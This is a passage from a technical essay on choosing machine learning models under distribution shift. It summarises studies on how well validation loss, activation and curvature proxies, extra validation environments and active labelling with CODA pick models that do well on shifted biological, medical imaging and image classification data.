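If the settings rank in exactly the same order in both environments, so r = 1, and s is 3 points, noise of 10 points reduces the measured correlation to 0.08. With noise of 2.5 points, the measured correlation is 0.59, and averaging five runs raises it to 0.88.

Better features and more runs reduce the noise n, but they do not necessarily change r. In the pool of ColoredMNIST classifiers above, r is −1 when colour reverses at test. Reducing n in that case would only make the rule select classifiers that rely on colour more consistently.

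### When the best model changes

In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026), Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues looked for changes of this kind in biological data. Their networks predicted properties of drug molecules, the fitness of protein variants, and how cells respond to drugs. In each repetition they trained 48 small networks that differed in learning rate, weight decay, dropout, width and depth. They then measured *rank transfer*, the rank correlation between the networks' validation losses and their losses on the new data. Rank transfer is 1 when both losses put the networks in the same order, and 0 when the validation order doesn't help predict the order on the new data.

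Rank transfer was between 0.44 and 0.77 on the molecular tasks, including those that tested molecules with unfamiliar core structures. It was 0.19 for drugs absent from training and about zero on the two protein tasks. Validation scores can therefore still help rank models for a new environment, even when every model is less accurate there.

When validation fails, one could try to choose by some property of the trained network that requires no new data. Nagarsekar and colleagues tested two. One is the average squared activation of the network's units on training examples, which they call a proxy because they derived it from a bound on the curvature of the loss. The other is the largest curvature of the training loss in any direction, based on the idea that flat minima generalise better. The table shows average results after they removed networks that had collapsed to nearly constant outputs:

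| Task and score | Rank transfer | Chosen by validation | Chosen by activation proxy | Chosen by curvature | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipophilicity, deliberately mismatched data (error, lower is better) | 0.72 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.663 | 0.673 |
| Response to new drugs (correlation, higher is better) | 0.19 | 0.485 | 0.480 | 0.477 | 0.480 |
| Amylase protein (rank correlation, higher is better) | 0.01 | 0.011 | −0.010 | −0.062 | −0.015 |
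| Hydrophobic Core protein (rank correlation, higher is better) | −0.10 | 0.320 | 0.303 | 0.229 | 0.312 |

The proxy chose networks as well as validation loss did where validation already worked, but it didn't help where validation failed. On Hydrophobic Core, ranking the networks by validation loss and the proxy together made the result significantly worse. The network chosen by validation loss alone had a mean squared error of 22.92, compared with 20.58 for the best network in the pool.

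The best network on the new data really was different from the one chosen by validation. Across repetitions, it had four times the width, about twice the learning rate, and less regularisation. The training set contained only the less fit half of the protein variants, and every variant in the new data was fitter than any in the training set. More validation data from the same range would not have shown which network could extrapolate.

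On most of the tasks, the activation proxy correlated with the generalisation gap, which is a network's loss on new data minus its training loss. But a network with a smaller gap can still have a higher loss on new data if its training loss is higher. For example, a network with a training loss of 0.25 and a gap of 0.10 has a loss of 0.35 on new data, while one with a training loss of 0.10 and a gap of 0.20 has a loss of 0.30.

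On Amylase, before the collapsed networks were removed from the pool, the proxy appeared to beat validation in all 20 repetitions. The network it typically chose had 99.8% of its units inactive, and its output barely changed from one protein to another. This resembles the trap at the zero predictor, and PAIR-s needs its accuracy cutoff to avoid the same problem. Nagarsekar and colleagues did not test invariance penalties as selection scores, but any score that falls as outputs shrink has this weakness.

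### Small and large losses in medical imaging

Even when models rank differently in a new environment, the loss from choosing the wrong one may be small. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, trained networks to outline polyps, breast lesions and skin lesions, then tested them on data from other sources, mostly other institutions. They used the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct outlines and is 1 for a perfect match. They made every choice using validation images from the training source, and used the scores on data from other sources only afterwards, to check those choices.

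In five of six searches over learning rates or the size of the trainable part, the validation choice was not the best on at least one shifted test set. This criterion is strict. If the validation choice had an independent 80% chance of being best on each of three test sets, it would still miss on at least one of them about half the time. One of the polyp searches shows how little such a miss can matter:

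| Learning rate | Validation | CVC-ColonDB | ETIS | CVC-T | Average of the three shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.887 | 0.726 | 0.651 | 0.856 | 0.744 |
| 0.003 | 0.871 | 0.729 | 0.569 | 0.827 | 0.709 |
| 0.001 | 0.896 | 0.720 | 0.687 | 0.863 | 0.757 |
| 0.0003 | 0.883 | 0.689 | 0.660 | 0.859 | 0.736 |

Validation selects a rate of 0.001. A rate of 0.003 is 0.009 better on CVC-ColonDB but 0.118 worse on ETIS. When Kutlusan and Li repeated one run with the same seed, its scores on shifted data changed by up to 0.013, so the difference on CVC-ColonDB could be noise. In a search on skin images, the validation choice lowered the score by 0.008 on one test set and by 0.002 on average. Kutlusan and Li conclude that the validation optimum isn't the best for every target, but that their searches show no measurable drop in score from using it.

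The loss from choosing by validation score is much larger when the choice is between different kinds of model. Kutlusan and Li also trained U-Nets, the usual networks for this task, from scratch and compared them with an adapted version of DINOv2, a network pretrained on 142 million images. On the breast validation images, the better U-Net scored 0.824 and DINOv2 0.803. On the two shifted breast datasets, the same U-Net scored 0.646 and 0.598, while DINOv2 scored 0.713 and 0.705. Choosing the U-Net for its validation score would therefore have lowered the score by 0.067 on the first shifted dataset and 0.107 on the second, far more than the noise. The validation set had only 54 images and each result came from a single run, but DINOv2 scored higher than both U-Nets on all eight shifted datasets across the three types of image.

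A validation score may be adequate for tuning a learning rate but misleading about whether to pretrain. Models that differ only in learning rate probably rely on similar features, whereas pretraining can change which features a model has. Choosing between ERM and a strong invariance penalty is more like deciding whether to pretrain, because the penalty is meant to change which features the model uses.

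### What a further validation environment adds

Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, measured how much a further environment helps in choosing a model. They used CIFAR-10-C, a set of photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, which they sorted into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. For each test group, they chose one model by validating on clean images, another by validating on images from the other three groups, and a third by validating on held-out images from the test group itself (the oracle). The candidate models combined several robust training techniques, such as blending examples or adding small worst-case changes to the inputs.

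| Images used for selection | Classification error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| Other corruption groups | 0.148 | 0.024 |
| Test corruption group (oracle) | 0.122 | 0.022 |

Selecting on the other groups closed 78% of the gap in classification error between clean selection and the oracle, and almost all of the gap in calibration error. Choosing a suitable method in advance also helped. Hanselle and colleagues got an error of 0.195 when they used only worst-case input changes and tuned the strength of those changes on clean images, compared with 0.240 when they used clean images to choose among all the combinations. Clean images give little reason to choose a technique that protects against corruption, so a larger set of candidates doesn't help much if the validation data can't identify the good ones.

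CIFAR-10-C is favourable to this rule because blur and noise both damage the image without changing what it shows, so protection against one may well help with the other. On a second task, Hanselle and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two AI responses people find more helpful and tested it on predicting which is more harmless. This task had only one shifted environment, so they could select either on the original task, which gave an error of 0.474 (guessing would give 0.5), or on labelled examples from the new one, which gave 0.321.

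*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result for image models tested on new combinations of familiar attributes, such as a known shape in a size that it never had in training. The paper compares rules for choosing which training checkpoint to keep, using more than 3,600 trained models. The baseline is an oracle, the highest test accuracy that the model reached at any point in training. Checkpoints selected by in-distribution accuracy scored 9.26 percentage points below the oracle on average, and those selected by accuracy on one held-out combination scored 9.97 points below. A weighted mix of both scores did not beat in-distribution accuracy alone.

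The further environment was probably too narrow here, since one combination says little about the others. On I-RAVEN, a set of images of simple shapes, in-distribution accuracy was 100% for all three of these networks, so it could not separate them. The held-out combination did separate them, but in the wrong order:

| Network | Held-out combination | Test combinations |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 86.7% | 47.4% |
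| DenseNet-201 | 80.9% | 25.3% |
| ConvNeXt-small | 68.7% | 68.8% |

On another dataset of simple shapes, dSprites, the held-out combination was more useful. A standard ResNet-18 and a model with a separate network for each attribute both had an in-distribution accuracy of 100%. The ResNet-18 scored 0% on both the held-out combination and the test combinations, while the other model scored 79.9% and 84.3%. Even a narrow additional environment can reveal a complete failure that doesn't show up in ordinary validation, although it may be too noisy to choose between models that partly succeed.

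### What a few labels from the test environment buy

Labels from the test environment make it possible to choose between classifiers without assuming that this environment resembles another one. In an extreme case, very few labels are enough. Suppose the candidates on ColoredMNIST are a classifier that uses only colour and one that uses only shape. When they disagree on an image from the test environment, the shape classifier is right 96% of the time. Labelling three such images and keeping the classifier that is right more often selects the shape classifier with a probability of 99.6%.

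Distinguishing between similar models takes many more labels. If two models disagree on 10% of images and their accuracies differ by one point, the better one is right on 55% of the disagreements. Choosing it with 95% confidence takes about 270 labelled disagreements, or about 2,700 images picked at random. However, choosing the wrong model would lower accuracy by only one point.

*Active model selection* saves labels by choosing which images a person should label. Kay and colleagues' method, CODA, starts with a pool of trained models and a set of unlabelled test images:

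1. Add up the models' predictions for each image to get a consensus label.
2. Compare each model with the consensus to estimate its *confusion matrix*, which records how often it predicts each class when each class is correct. Keep a probability distribution over these values, because the consensus may be wrong.
3. Calculate the probability that each model is the most accurate.
4. Find the image whose label should most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best, ask a person to label it, and update the confusion matrices. Then return to step 3.

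For step 3, let f_k(x) be the probability density that model k has accuracy x, and F_l(x) the probability that model l has an accuracy of at most x. Treating the models as independent, the probability that k is best is

P_k = ∫ f_k(x) · Π_{l≠k} F_l(x) dx, with x running from 0 to 1.

Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 image and text tasks with more than 3,500 models in total. CODA found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and with fewer than 100 labels more than 80% of the time. It beat the five other methods, including random sampling, on 18 of the tasks.

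Four of the tasks come from WILDS. Their pools contain ERM, IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO models, saved after every epoch. Kay and colleagues included only WILDS tasks where the usual validation sets led to a choice more than one point below the best model, so these are cases where labels should help. Without test labels, choosing by validation accuracy on source data cost 4.3 points on Camelyon17 and 9.8 on iWildCam. With labels, the average gap to the best model in the pool, in percentage points, was:

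| Dataset | 50 random labels | 50 labels chosen by CODA | 100 random labels | 100 labels chosen by CODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| iWildCam | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| FMoW | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| CivilComments | 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 2.8 |

On Camelyon17, using 50 random labels to choose a model recovered most of the accuracy lost by choosing on validation scores. Fifty labels are too few to measure accuracy to within half a point, so the pool presumably contained many models close to the best. CODA's choices over the first 100 labels were worse than those from random sampling, with a total gap to the best model of 289 points compared with 175.

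Much of CODA's early advantage on other tasks comes from the unlabelled images. Kay and colleagues also tested the consensus step without labels on 12 tasks that transfer between photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches. The average gap to the best model was about 1.1 points, compared with 2.4 for validation on source data. On 11 of the 12 tasks, the gap after 50 labels was the same as with none. Using the consensus this way is risky when most of the pool relies on the same shortcut, because the consensus then follows the shortcut too, and a model that avoids it starts with a low estimated accuracy that the labels have to correct.

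CODA can also fail when one class is much more common than the others. On CivilComments, the best model by overall accuracy was right on 98% of the majority class but 54% of the minority class, and CODA at first gave the minority class too much weight. On CoLA, a language task, CODA had switched by the 70th label to a model that always predicts the same class. After 100 labels, the model it chose was 56 points below the best, compared with 2.9 points for random sampling.

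Labels can help select a model only from those that training has produced. If every model in the pool relies on colour, even a complete set of test labels cannot help select one that relies on shape, though the labels could be used to refit the last layer.
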